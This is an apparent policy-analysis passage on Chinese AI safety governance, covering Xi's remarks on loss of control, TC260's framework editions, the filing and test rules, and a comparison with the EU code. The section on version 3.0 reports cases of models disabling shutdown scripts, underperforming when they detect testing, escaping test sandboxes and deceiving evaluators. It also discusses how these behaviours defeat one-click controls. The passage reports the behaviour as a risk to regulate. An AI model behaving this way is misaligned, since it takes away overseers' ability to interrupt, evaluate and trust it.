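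The remark was about future industries in general, not AI specifically. *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026) lists the priorities as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and sixth-generation mobile networks. Loss of control would therefore include an engineered microbe escaping from a factory as well as a rogue robot. Xi also said that the purpose of good regulation was to create a favourable environment for innovation and industry.

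Xi may have spoken about AI in particular earlier. *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026), an Economist article of 17 April, reports that Xi raised a potential loss of control over frontier AI, "perhaps for the first time", in an early-2026 speech that it does not date. The article cannot be based on the *Qiushi* text of the 30 January speech, which had not yet been published. Its source may be an account of the 20 January meeting, though this is a guess. If so, Xi had raised the subject with officials six months before he raised it in public.

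The same article describes incidents that made the subject more urgent in the spring. In March hundreds of people queued outside the headquarters of the internet company Tencent to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Some users then lost sensitive data, and regulators banned the software in banks and other sensitive sectors. Late that month more than a hundred robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan, stranding passengers on highways for up to two hours, and senior officials met to discuss such failures. A state think tank also found that 59 per cent of workers worried in 2025 that AI might replace them, up from 49 per cent a year earlier. Matt Sheehan told the magazine that it is hard to know whether the elite worries about the technology itself or about the public's anxiety. The spring incidents came after Xi's remarks in January, but they may help to explain why he said more in July.

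### The state security minister's article

Chen Yixin, head of China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, published a long article in *Qiushi* in April 2026. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) sorts the threats in the article into six categories: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers.

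Chen (2026) treats AI as part of the technology contest, and writes in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* that competition between the great powers has reached the stage of "close-quarters combat". His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where AI helped to combine intelligence, advise commanders, identify targets, support operations and shape opinion. Chen thought the conflict had shown the world what AI could do to warfare and even to human civilisation. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) focused on the same passage.

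In this passage, Chen describes the danger as AI that works as intended in the hands of another government, and does not discuss a system that its own operators cannot stop. An earlier article of his, which Liu summarised for the South China Morning Post (*From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure*), had a similar slant, warning about cyberattacks, data leaks, disinformation and AI-driven "cognitive warfare". The intelligence service's view matters for any limit on frontier AI, because a ministry that regards AI as the next battlefield will probably consider how a limit affects China's position relative to the United States before it considers whether the limit makes anyone safer.

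### An essay on tools and masters

At a national conference of scientists on 8 July 2026, Xi said the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was "increasingly evident". He asked officials to follow new technologies closely and keep science and technology "safe and controllable".

A week later *Qiushi*, the Party's top journal, published online *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* (2026), an essay under the pen name Wen Ping that quotes and builds on these remarks. Such a commentary ranks well below a speech by Xi, but the journal would hardly publish one on this subject in the week of the Shanghai conference if it departed from the leadership's position.

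Wen Ping worries that people will give up their own judgement and submit to algorithms. Workers might become appendages who label data, and people might come to see themselves and one another through user profiles and input-output ratios. Wen sees a deeper danger in AI deciding who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question how it works. Wen quotes Marx on machines as extensions of human powers, and Confucius on the gentleman who is "not a vessel". Wen's proposed remedies are clearer laws, ethical review from research to deployment, liability for companies and better public understanding of AI.

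Wen's essay rests on the premise that AI, however complex, remains "materialized labor" and an extension of the human intellect. On that view, AI has no aims of its own, and people lose control by handing it to machines. Wen does not discuss the possibility of a model deceiving its developers or resisting being switched off, which would not fit easily into the argument. Some Western safety researchers, however, share Wen's worry about the slow transfer of decisions from people to AI systems, which they call "gradual disempowerment" and consider dangerous even if no system ever rebels.

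### The Shanghai speech, phrase by phrase

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July, and near the start of his speech he asked four questions. The first was "How to get along with thinking machines?" Another was how to ensure *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), has "security" for *anquan*, while an unofficial translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), has "safety".

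The main safety passage is the second of the speech's four "observations". Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI (内生和衍生风险, literally risks that arise from within and derived risks). He did not define either term. An inherent risk is presumably one that comes from the system itself, such as a model behaving in ways its developers did not foresee. A secondary risk would follow from its use, such as taxi drivers losing their jobs. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Xiaomeng Lu found the phrase's prominence notable because leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it perfunctorily in a catch-all reference.

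Xi then proposed to every country the measures he had instructed Chinese officials to take in April 2025: laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The measures were meant to prevent abuse and malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

With that last phrase Xi restored wording from the 2023 Initiative that the Action Plan had left out. The Initiative placed the duty on developers, but Xi said "we" in the Shanghai speech.

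In the next sentence, Xi said countries should also "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and oppose placing one country's security above that of others. He named no one, but Chinese officials regularly make this complaint about American export controls. A limit on frontier AI might well require some governments to deny others chips, model weights or know-how, and they would probably justify it on security grounds. Beijing could cite this sentence against any such measure, just as it could cite the Initiative's clause on equal rights.

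An American negotiator could easily reply that Beijing also defines national security broadly. In his *Qiushi* article, Chen credits China's approach with withstanding political, economic, ideological and natural risks. China also restricts exports for security reasons, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Beijing's objection may still be sincere despite this double standard, and Beijing is likely to raise it whenever Washington presents a restriction on China as a safety measure.

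Later in the speech, Xi claimed that China was already "continuously improving" its laws and ethical rules so that the "fine steed" of AI would gallop with speed and stability. He mentioned loss of control only in the closing passage, after his pledges to developing countries, when he said governments must make oversight "precise and effective" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This wording implies that such measures already exist, but Xi did not say which he meant. On the five-level scale, he named a risk and stated a principle.

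### How much of each text is about risk

The shares below are based on rough counts of English words or Chinese characters. For the Shanghai speech, the risk share covers the safety passage (except its sentence on national security), the paragraph on China's own safety work, three of the opening questions, and the closing remark on loss of control.

| Text | Risk | Development | Dangers mentioned |
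| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politburo session, April 2025 (summary) | About 13% | About 75% | "Unprecedented risks", none specified |
| Party School speech, 20 January 2026 | One clause on AI | Most of the speech, with Party discipline | "Hidden dangers" |
| Politburo session, 30 January 2026 (summary) | About 4% | About 90% | "Related risks" |
| The same session (full speech) | About 5% | About 90% | Loss of control, ethical lapses, data misuse |
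| Chen's survey of foreign threats, April 2026 | Two sentences on AI | AI only as a contest between states | AI in war |
| Wen Ping's essay, July 2026 | Nearly all | The opening and a few clauses | People submitting to algorithms |
| Shanghai speech, 17 July 2026 | About 14% | About 30% | Inherent and secondary risks, misuse, loss of control |

Risk took up about the same share of the Shanghai speech as of the April 2025 summary, roughly an eighth to a seventh. Xi said much less about industry in Shanghai and more about international cooperation, respect for different cultures and the merits of WAICO. The new element on risk was therefore the vocabulary. These shares are a crude measure, because a session on future industries will naturally be about industry, and officials may pay more attention to a single new phrase from Xi than to a paragraph of familiar ones.

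### Whose control, and over what

Rebecca Arcesati considers the Shanghai speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, and stresses that he made it in public. She thinks the January remark concerned future technologies in general. The Economist's report gives some reason to doubt that the speech was his first such mention, but not that it was public.

Arcesati thinks that by "loss of control" Xi probably meant AI systems running amok, and that the phrase about inherent risks could indicate a stronger worry that they might behave unpredictably. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders are concerned about the alignment problem as AI safety researchers understand it, in which systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. She writes that the *Qiushi* essay, taken at face value, suggests the Party leans towards a wider idea of human control that includes human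 judgement and power, whereas debates abroad emphasise existential risk from superintelligence.

The Chinese term, *shikong*, does little to settle the matter. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguishes two ordinary uses of the word: a thing no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes, or people have lost the ability to manage it. The term would cover both the Wuhan robotaxis and an AI system that copied itself to servers abroad to avoid being shut down.

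Xi's phrase is probably meant to be that broad. Chinese leaders tend to choose terms that several ministries can use, and this one suits the police, the industry ministry and the AI safety laboratories. On that reading, it covers the scenarios that alignment researchers fear without giving them priority. Some Western readers hoped for more when they saw the words "loss of control", but the phrase does give Chinese researchers who work on those scenarios official language to cite.

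Lu explains the timing by arguing that Beijing takes up safety more readily as its models near the frontier. Lu sees the incentive to do so particularly in markets where Chinese and American companies compete, and leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The Economist quotes a government adviser in Beijing who expects the Party, if forced to choose, to put its technological goals above all else, because winning the AI race is "life or death".

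Arcesati suggests watching how officials respond to the signal, and whether it speeds up technical safety research or only tightens government control of the industry. Even tighter control might be hard to interpret. In July the media reported that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models, and she could not tell whether the motive was fear of misaligned AI or of leaking valuable technology.

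## The TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), which lists AI risks and ways to address them, every September since 2024. The two latest editions sort the risks into three classes. Inherent risks (内生安全风险) come from flaws in the technology, application risks (应用安全风险) come from how people use it, and secondary risks (衍生安全风险), which some translations call "derivative", come from its effects on society. Xi Jinping used two of these terms, which TC260 had already adopted, when he asked the Shanghai conference in July 2026 to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously.

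Companies do not have to follow the AI Safety Governance Framework, but it is the most technical official Chinese statement on AI risk. It goes into much more detail than Xi has about how a model might deceive its developers or escape their control.

### Version 1.0: twenty-six risks

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. According to Geopolitechs, the committee gathered views from across the AI community so that companies would find the framework practical and accept it. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) opens with a list of aims that seems to reflect this consultation. It asks readers to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and in the next line it makes preventing risk "the starting point and ultimate goal". It doesn't specify which aim gives way when the two conflict.

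The framework sets out four principles. Regulators should tolerate experiments but act in time against threats to national security, the public interest or people's rights. They should adjust their measures quickly as risks change. Technical and managerial measures should work together, with developers, service providers and users each responsible for their own part. The fourth principle is international cooperation.

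The framework then lists 26 risks, half of them inherent and half arising from use. The inherent risks are mostly familiar engineering problems, such as models whose reasoning nobody can trace, invented facts, poisoned training data, stolen parameters and software back doors. One is political. Under supply chain security, the framework includes the use of export restrictions by "certain countries" to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. This puts American chip controls on China's list of AI safety risks, alongside hallucination and data leaks. The proposed remedies include open-source release and joint development of chips.

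The 13 application risks cover cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics. They include disinformation and threats to "ideological security", as one would expect from a committee under the CAC. They also include the misuse of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In that entry, the framework warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The entry also covers cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically, while a separate entry covers ordinary cyberattacks.

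The last risk on the list is AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". Such a system might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. This is close to what alignment researchers fear. TC260 published the list 22 months before Xi spoke of loss of control in Shanghai.

The countermeasure is much weaker than the warning. A table at the end of the document matches every risk to technical measures. The only one listed for AI seizing control is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public safety should have emergency management and control measures. That might help a power company whose AI system misbehaved, but it would not apply to a laboratory that had trained a dangerous model and not yet deployed it.

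TC260 also places responsibility for human control on users in key sectors, even though the Global AI Governance Initiative, which version 1.0 was meant to implement, placed it on developers. TC260 asks these users to make sure that AI acts under human authorisation, and to be able to switch back quickly to people or older methods after an accident. The ten guidelines for developers cover data, bias, testing and version management, and one calls for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep value and ethical risks in check, but none mentions human control.

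Version 1.0 goes further than the Initiative or the 2025 Action Plan on one point. It proposes that the state register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and require safety protection for them from design to maintenance. The threshold applies to the most capable systems, but version 1.0 gives no number for it. It also does not specify whether a regulator could refuse to register a system, so the proposal falls short of a binding limit.

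### Version 2.0: weapons, open models and human control

A year later, on 15 September 2025, the CAC presented version 2.0 at the cybersecurity week in Kunming. This time the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, led the drafting, according to *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025). Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei, along with leading laboratories, universities and the best-connected state technical institutes.

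According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), the preface attributes the update to progress "beyond expectation". The drafters had in mind reasoning models and small, capable open models that almost anyone can run.

Version 2.0 added a category of secondary risks, including falling demand for labour, the strain that data centres put on electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. It also treated the most extreme scenario as less remote, stating that nobody can rule out a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which systems might compete with humanity for control.

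The framework also became more specific about weapons. It says that developers train AI models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also look up documents while they answer. Terrorists could exploit both, it warns. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably includes dual-use knowledge.

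Version 2.0 calls this risk "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons. Because the phrase here refers to the spread of knowledge, counting mentions of "loss of control" in version 2.0 would overstate how much of it concerns AI systems escaping human control. The description of the risk has changed since version 1.0, but the recommended measure, that developers keep sensitive weapons data out of training, appears in both versions in nearly the same words.

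Version 2.0 also warns more sharply about open models but offers little in response. Sheehan and Singer consider it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open weights. It warns that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models". Its response is one sentence on strengthening the assessment of how security flaws spread, which does not address criminals and which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

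Version 2.0 offered more on AI that escapes human control. It added a fifth principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application and preventing loss of control"), and an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. The first is a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Version 2.0 also recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

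Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the safety guidelines of version 2.0, arranged by stage of a system's life, and compares the document to an instruction manual where version 1.0 had been a declaration. Between them, the two editions ask developers and service providers for roughly the following:

- In training, keep out data on weapons, make the model easier to explain, and train it on hostile inputs so that it learns to resist them.
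- In testing, run regular safety evaluations with stated objectives, by hand and by machine, use isolated test environments, and write a report with a plan for improvement.
- At release, check outside tools for vulnerabilities and keep the ability to return to an earlier version.
- In operation, keep logs, watermark AI-generated output, monitor risks in real time and report incidents to the authorities.
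- In an emergency, cut the system off or hand control to a person.

These measures are sensible, and many developers elsewhere already take some of them. How well they work depends on details that a general list leaves out, such as what an evaluation should measure and which result counts as a failure.

Official commentary on the new edition was enthusiastic. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that it made a "major leap" in the logic of governance. According to Jiang's summary, Wang thought the core objective had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, in order to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology thought the new principle should guard against runaway risks to human survival. In another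 commentary, which Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

Wang is not an outside judge, since the laboratory's director now chairs TC260's AI working group. "Major leap" also overstates the change in the text, because version 1.0 had already described AI seizing control, and preventing loss of control is only one of five principles. The commentary is better evidence of what the CAC was willing to have people emphasise, since the regulator had worked mostly on political content but published an article about the survival of humanity on its own website.

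### How a risk gets its grade

In version 1.0 the drafters had mentioned grading AI systems without explaining how. Version 2.0 has five grades of risk, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three criteria decide the grade:

1. The application scenario: what people use the system for.
2. The level of intelligence: how capable the system is.
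3. The scale of application: how widely people use it.

A chatbot that takes restaurant bookings would be rated low risk even with millions of users, because little depends on it, while an agent that controls part of a power grid would be rated much higher even with a single user. The criteria leave a lot to judgement in cases between these extremes, and Sheehan and Singer call the system high-level and a bit bureaucratic. The drafters expect each sector's regulators to adapt it, so bank and health regulators could set their own versions.

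Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal national standard for classification and grading. Its title, according to SESEC, ends with "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application", and two of the three criteria also concern use. This focus on use suits a regulator dealing with hospitals and banks but not frontier AI, because a very capable model may be most dangerous while its developer is still testing it, before it has any application or users outside the company.

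### Version 3.0: models that resist shutdown

TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the cybersecurity week in Jinan. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on Xinhua's website, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology support as lead institutions. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reflects the speech Xi had already given in Shanghai. It says it seeks answers to the four questions he asked there, calls for WAICO to serve as a platform for cooperation, and repeats his formula of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

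The framework's preface raises a concern that Xi had not voiced in Shanghai. It says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which models help to make better models. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control.

Most of the new material concerns agents and embodied AI. An appendix on managing the risks of agents fills nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the grading principles. Wen Yuheng, of the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the change reflects a new kind of danger, in which an agent's actions in a virtual space now have effects in the physical world, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

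Under the heading "behaviour departing from expectations" (行为偏离预期), TC260 describes models that gain system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people who evaluate them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A text box gives cases from industry reports without naming any company. Some models that received a command to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Others broke out of their isolated environment and intruded into real outside systems to raise their test scores.

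TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges operational control, the ability to interrupt a system (可中断性) and the validity of safety evaluations. This is correct, and it weakens TC260's own earlier advice. One-click control helps little if a model disables the switch, and an evaluation proves little if the model recognises that it is being tested. Nobody in China or elsewhere has a complete answer to this problem, so it would be unfair to fault TC260 in particular for lacking one. But the problem means that the safeguards in version 2.0 were least dependable in the extreme situations they were meant for.

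TC260 classifies this behaviour as an inherent risk and a complete loss of human control over AI as a secondary one. This gives some support to Rebecca Arcesati's suggestion that Xi's phrase about inherent risks could signal a worry about unpredictable behaviour. The support is limited because version 3.0 came out two months after the speech and cannot show what Xi had in mind.

The framework now has a separate section on cyberattacks, with three entries. It warns that AI gives attackers skills they lacked and that older defences relying on fixed rules fall behind. The third entry warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to break into a system, which in severe cases could cause a large-scale incident without warning. The framework reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations in research and testing, and have got past the limits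 of the test environment.

They also compare open and closed models more evenly than before. The developer alone designs a closed model's safety mechanisms, and outsiders can hardly audit them. With an open model, users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and nobody can update every copy. The admission about open models is more awkward for China, whose leading companies mostly publish their weights. It is also in tension with the NDRC's and the CAC's texts from two months earlier, which offered open source to developing countries as a public good.

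### An open-weight model that helps with a pathogen

In this hypothetical case, a Chinese company is about to publish the weights of a general-purpose model when its testers find that the model gives a person with basic training in biology substantial help in making a dangerous virus. The grade below is a judgement, because the criteria allow more than one.

Using a model to make a weapon is an application risk, in the real-world category, because the harm comes from what a person does with the model. Publishing the weights adds an inherent risk, because anyone can then remove the company's safeguards.

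The grade depends heavily on how the assessor interprets the scenario. The model is highly capable, and its scale of use could be worldwide after release. If the assessor takes the scenario to be the company's intended use, such as office work and homework, the grade might stop at "considerable". If the scenario is the worst plausible use, "major" or "extremely serious" would fit. The second interpretation is surely the sensible one for a pathogen, but an assessor who usually grades applications may well use the first.

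Before release, the company is advised to remove sensitive biological data from the training set and retrain the model, restrict functions that people might abuse, and write up the test results with a plan for improvement. Removing the data would probably reduce the danger but not eliminate it, since someone could later train the open model on the removed papers.

Once the weights are public, most of the other measures stop working. Version 1.0 recommends tracing the end use of AI systems to keep them away from weapons, but a developer cannot see how a downloaded model is used. The developer can return its own service to an earlier version or shut it off with one click, but neither action affects downloaded copies. It can still report the problem to the authorities, who could warn laboratories and hospitals. Preventing misuse therefore depends mainly on the decision to publish the weights,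 yet version 1.0's guidelines for developers call for a test report without saying that any result should stop a release.

If the company ignores all this, the framework itself carries no fine or loss of licence, and no office enforces it. The company could still be penalised if it breaks binding rules on cybersecurity or on filing its service with the CAC. A company that publicly declares it follows a recommended standard must comply with that standard, but TC260 issued the framework as a technical document, so this duty would probably begin only when the relevant part became a standard.

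Regulators may nonetheless use the framework informally. Wen told state television that it is not mandatory law but a ruler (一把尺子) that officials can use to measure a company, according to the interview text published by 华侨网, a Canadian Chinese-language site, as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The presenter said that version 3.0 sets out prohibited acts and red lines for downloading and using open models. These prohibitions are advisory as long as they appear only in a voluntary document, but a company that depended on the CAC's goodwill would probably follow them anyway, particularly after the DiDi case.

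### Beside the EU's code of practice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists version 2.0 among non-binding guidance for managing the risks of general-purpose AI, and mentions it alongside the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as one of the main new resources since early 2025. The European code is also voluntary, but it is based on a binding law, the EU's AI Act. Companies can sign the code to show that they meet the act's duties, which still apply to companies that refuse to sign.

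| | TC260 framework | EU code and AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Registration above "a certain threshold" in version 1.0, with no number; five grades since version 2.0 | The act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations; signatories then define their own risk tiers |
| Stop conditions | Circuit breakers and one-click control for running systems | Development or release goes ahead only if the company judges the risk acceptable |
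| External checks | Company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, all as guidance | Oversight by a board committee or independent bodies, outside evaluators with exceptions, and an EU office with powers to enforce the act |

The TC260 framework and the European code differ most on stop conditions. TC260's switches act on a system that is already running, while the European code also requires companies to decide in advance how much risk is unacceptable. METR (2025), an American organisation that tests frontier models, has written a model safety framework for companies that includes a method for making this decision. It covers cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An earlier edition drew mainly on a draft of the European code, though METR cautioned that nobody had reviewed it for legal compliance and that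 it was not METR's ideal framework. METR also published that edition in simplified Chinese, so Chinese developers could adopt it without translating it.

The European rule also has a weakness in that the company does the judging. Measure 8.1 of the code even lets a signatory assign oversight to a committee of its own management body (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025).

On external checks, the Chinese design looks at least as strong on paper. When version 3.0 came out, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the three layers to state television and added that testing should run through the whole process and change with the technology. But third parties cannot verify much until the necessary tests exist. In the same report, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, the China National Radio website, 2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that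 China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

Some of the contrast comes from the documents' different scopes. The safety part of the European code covers only a handful of the most capable models. The TC260 framework is meant to cover every use of AI, from bank software to care robots, so a single numerical threshold for all of them would make little sense.

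The framework does address frontier risk in particular, but still in almost no detail. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on how China might prepare for such disasters, points out that TC260 calls for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. The phrase does not appear in version 1.0, and in version 3.0 the task is still to "actively study" (积极研究) such guidelines. If TC260 ever writes them, they would be the natural place for a threshold and a stop condition.

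### Diplomacy, or a plan for regulators at home

Sheehan and Singer mostly rejected the idea that version 2.0 was an exercise in diplomacy. Some facts could suggest that the whole series was one, since TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way of carrying out Xi's Initiative and issued official English translations of all three versions. But the CAC released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, and at the UN General Assembly the following week China promoted a different, vague initiative on spreading AI through the economy. Most importantly, the framework had already produced results at home. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and by the autumn of 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force.

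They compare the framework with the voluntary AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, and expect China to turn its own into standards and regulatory tools much faster. In their view, Beijing hopes standards and model evaluations will let it manage the risks without burdensome new regulations. They warn that both the standards and the evaluations are immature, and that China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks. They also doubt that the new risks will displace political content, which has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and do not think the framework lays the groundwork for a specific international agreement.

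Geopolitechs, by contrast, argues that the CAC has grown cautious since its rules on generative AI and has not rushed to issue new binding ones. In its view, the CAC uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence in the meantime. Sheehan and Singer would expect some of the framework's passages on weapons and loss of control to reappear as standards. If Geopolitechs is right, those passages could stay in the framework for years, growing more detailed every September.

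The record so far fits either reading. Labelling was an easy place to start, because labels cost developers little and help the CAC police information. The mandatory standard for agents, now in preparation, will be a harder test. TC260's fifth principle lists agents going out of control (智能体行为失控) among the prominent risks, and a binding standard that required developers to prove they can interrupt an agent would turn that concern into a legal requirement.

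## Chinese law: what developers are obliged to do

TC260's framework is voluntary. The main binding rules for Chinese chatbots and image generators are still the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023.

### Who must file, and which tests a model must pass

The 2023 measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

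Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", a phrase from earlier rules on online platforms. In practice, the provider of a chatbot that anyone can use normally has to file. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, a paper from DeepSeek and Alibaba criticises the "public opinion" definition as vague and warns that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks.

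Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, describe the result as a "dual filing". A company files the generative part of its product with the provincial office of the CAC, and any search or ranking algorithm with the central CAC. It has to disclose how it manages risk, protects data, keeps records, moderates content and provides for human oversight. It also submits assessments of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity assessment presumably covers whether outsiders can break into the system, not whether the system can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

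According to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, 611 services had completed the filing by 1 November 2025, 73 of them in the previous two months. Another 306 applications that call an already filed model had gone through a lighter registration with local offices. Regulators reject some applicants, often with little explanation, so the filing is a binding limit in the sense used here.

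TC260 set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024, and a recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in training data and output. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and inaccuracy.

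For the main test, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draws at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds questions the model should decline, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those drawn. A third holds questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse every sensitive question.

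The 31 risks do not include helping with a cyberattack or a weapon. The same document asks providers to watch for long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and people using models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no question bank or pass mark for these risks, so a model that handled every political question as required could pass even if it also wrote working malware.

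Enforcement has followed the same priorities. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly those with many users or illegal content. They also cite a criminal case, the ongoing prosecution of Alien Chat's founder over pornographic output. Bird & Bird report that in November 2025 the CAC disciplined a group of apps for failing to label AI-generated content and removed some of them from app stores.

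### The Cybersecurity Law, incident reports and mandatory standards

In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding its first mention of AI, with effect from 1 January 2026. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2025), the new article commits the state to supporting basic research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical norms and safety oversight. The article contains no mechanism for doing so. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it signals attention to AI but adds no legal requirements.

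The clause may matter more because it is in a statute than because of what it says. The CAC needs a basis in higher law to impose new duties, and it could now cite a statute that mentions AI safety oversight. That would probably support a testing requirement, but it would be a weak basis for a ban on training large models, because a commitment to stronger oversight does not clearly authorize prohibitions.

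The CAC's incident-reporting rules, in force since 1 November 2025, sort cybersecurity incidents into four levels of severity. An operator must report any incident rated "relatively major" or higher, with a preliminary report within four hours of discovery, a full report within 72 hours and an analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. A leak of a million people's personal data or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) reaches that level. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, fines for the most serious violations can reach 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million yuan for an individual.

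These thresholds measure damage that has already happened. A developer who found that its model had disabled a shutdown script in a test would not have to report it under them, since no data leaked and nobody lost money. The rules also appear not to cover incidents abroad, so a developer would have no duty to report that somebody had used its downloaded model against a hospital in Brazil. TC260 has issued separate guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but Concordia AI found that they mention frontier risks only briefly.

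The two mandatory standards that TC260's AI working group took up in spring 2026 come closer. The one on companion chatbots supports rules that the CAC promulgated in April 2026 after a public draft. Those rules require a companion service with a million registered users to undergo a security assessment, and they require app stores to check compliance before listing it. According to SESEC, the working group's leaders expect the standard to be approved in April 2027. It covers emotional dependence, privacy and the protection of children, which are serious problems but not frontier ones.

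The second mandatory standard, on AI agents, does bear on loss of control. The CAC proposed it, and the state telecoms company China Mobile is leading the drafting. It covers agents that can use tools on a phone, on a computer or in the cloud. Its planned provisions include human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs, blocking of abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown. If the shutdown provision survives the drafting, Chinese companies could not legally sell an agent without a way to shut it down. How much this achieves depends on whether the test checks only that a shutdown mechanism exists or also that the agent cannot disable it.

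On paper, the working group is well placed to write the harder kind of test. Its vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response centre, a telecoms research academy, the police ministry's Third Research Institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). At its first meeting the chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's published priorities for 2026 are closer to everyday regulation and include agent safety, guardrails and the grading of applications. In May the committee added guidelines on the ethics of AI applications. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) explains that these put national interest and social order first and create no new rules.

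### The Five-Year Plan and the missing AI law

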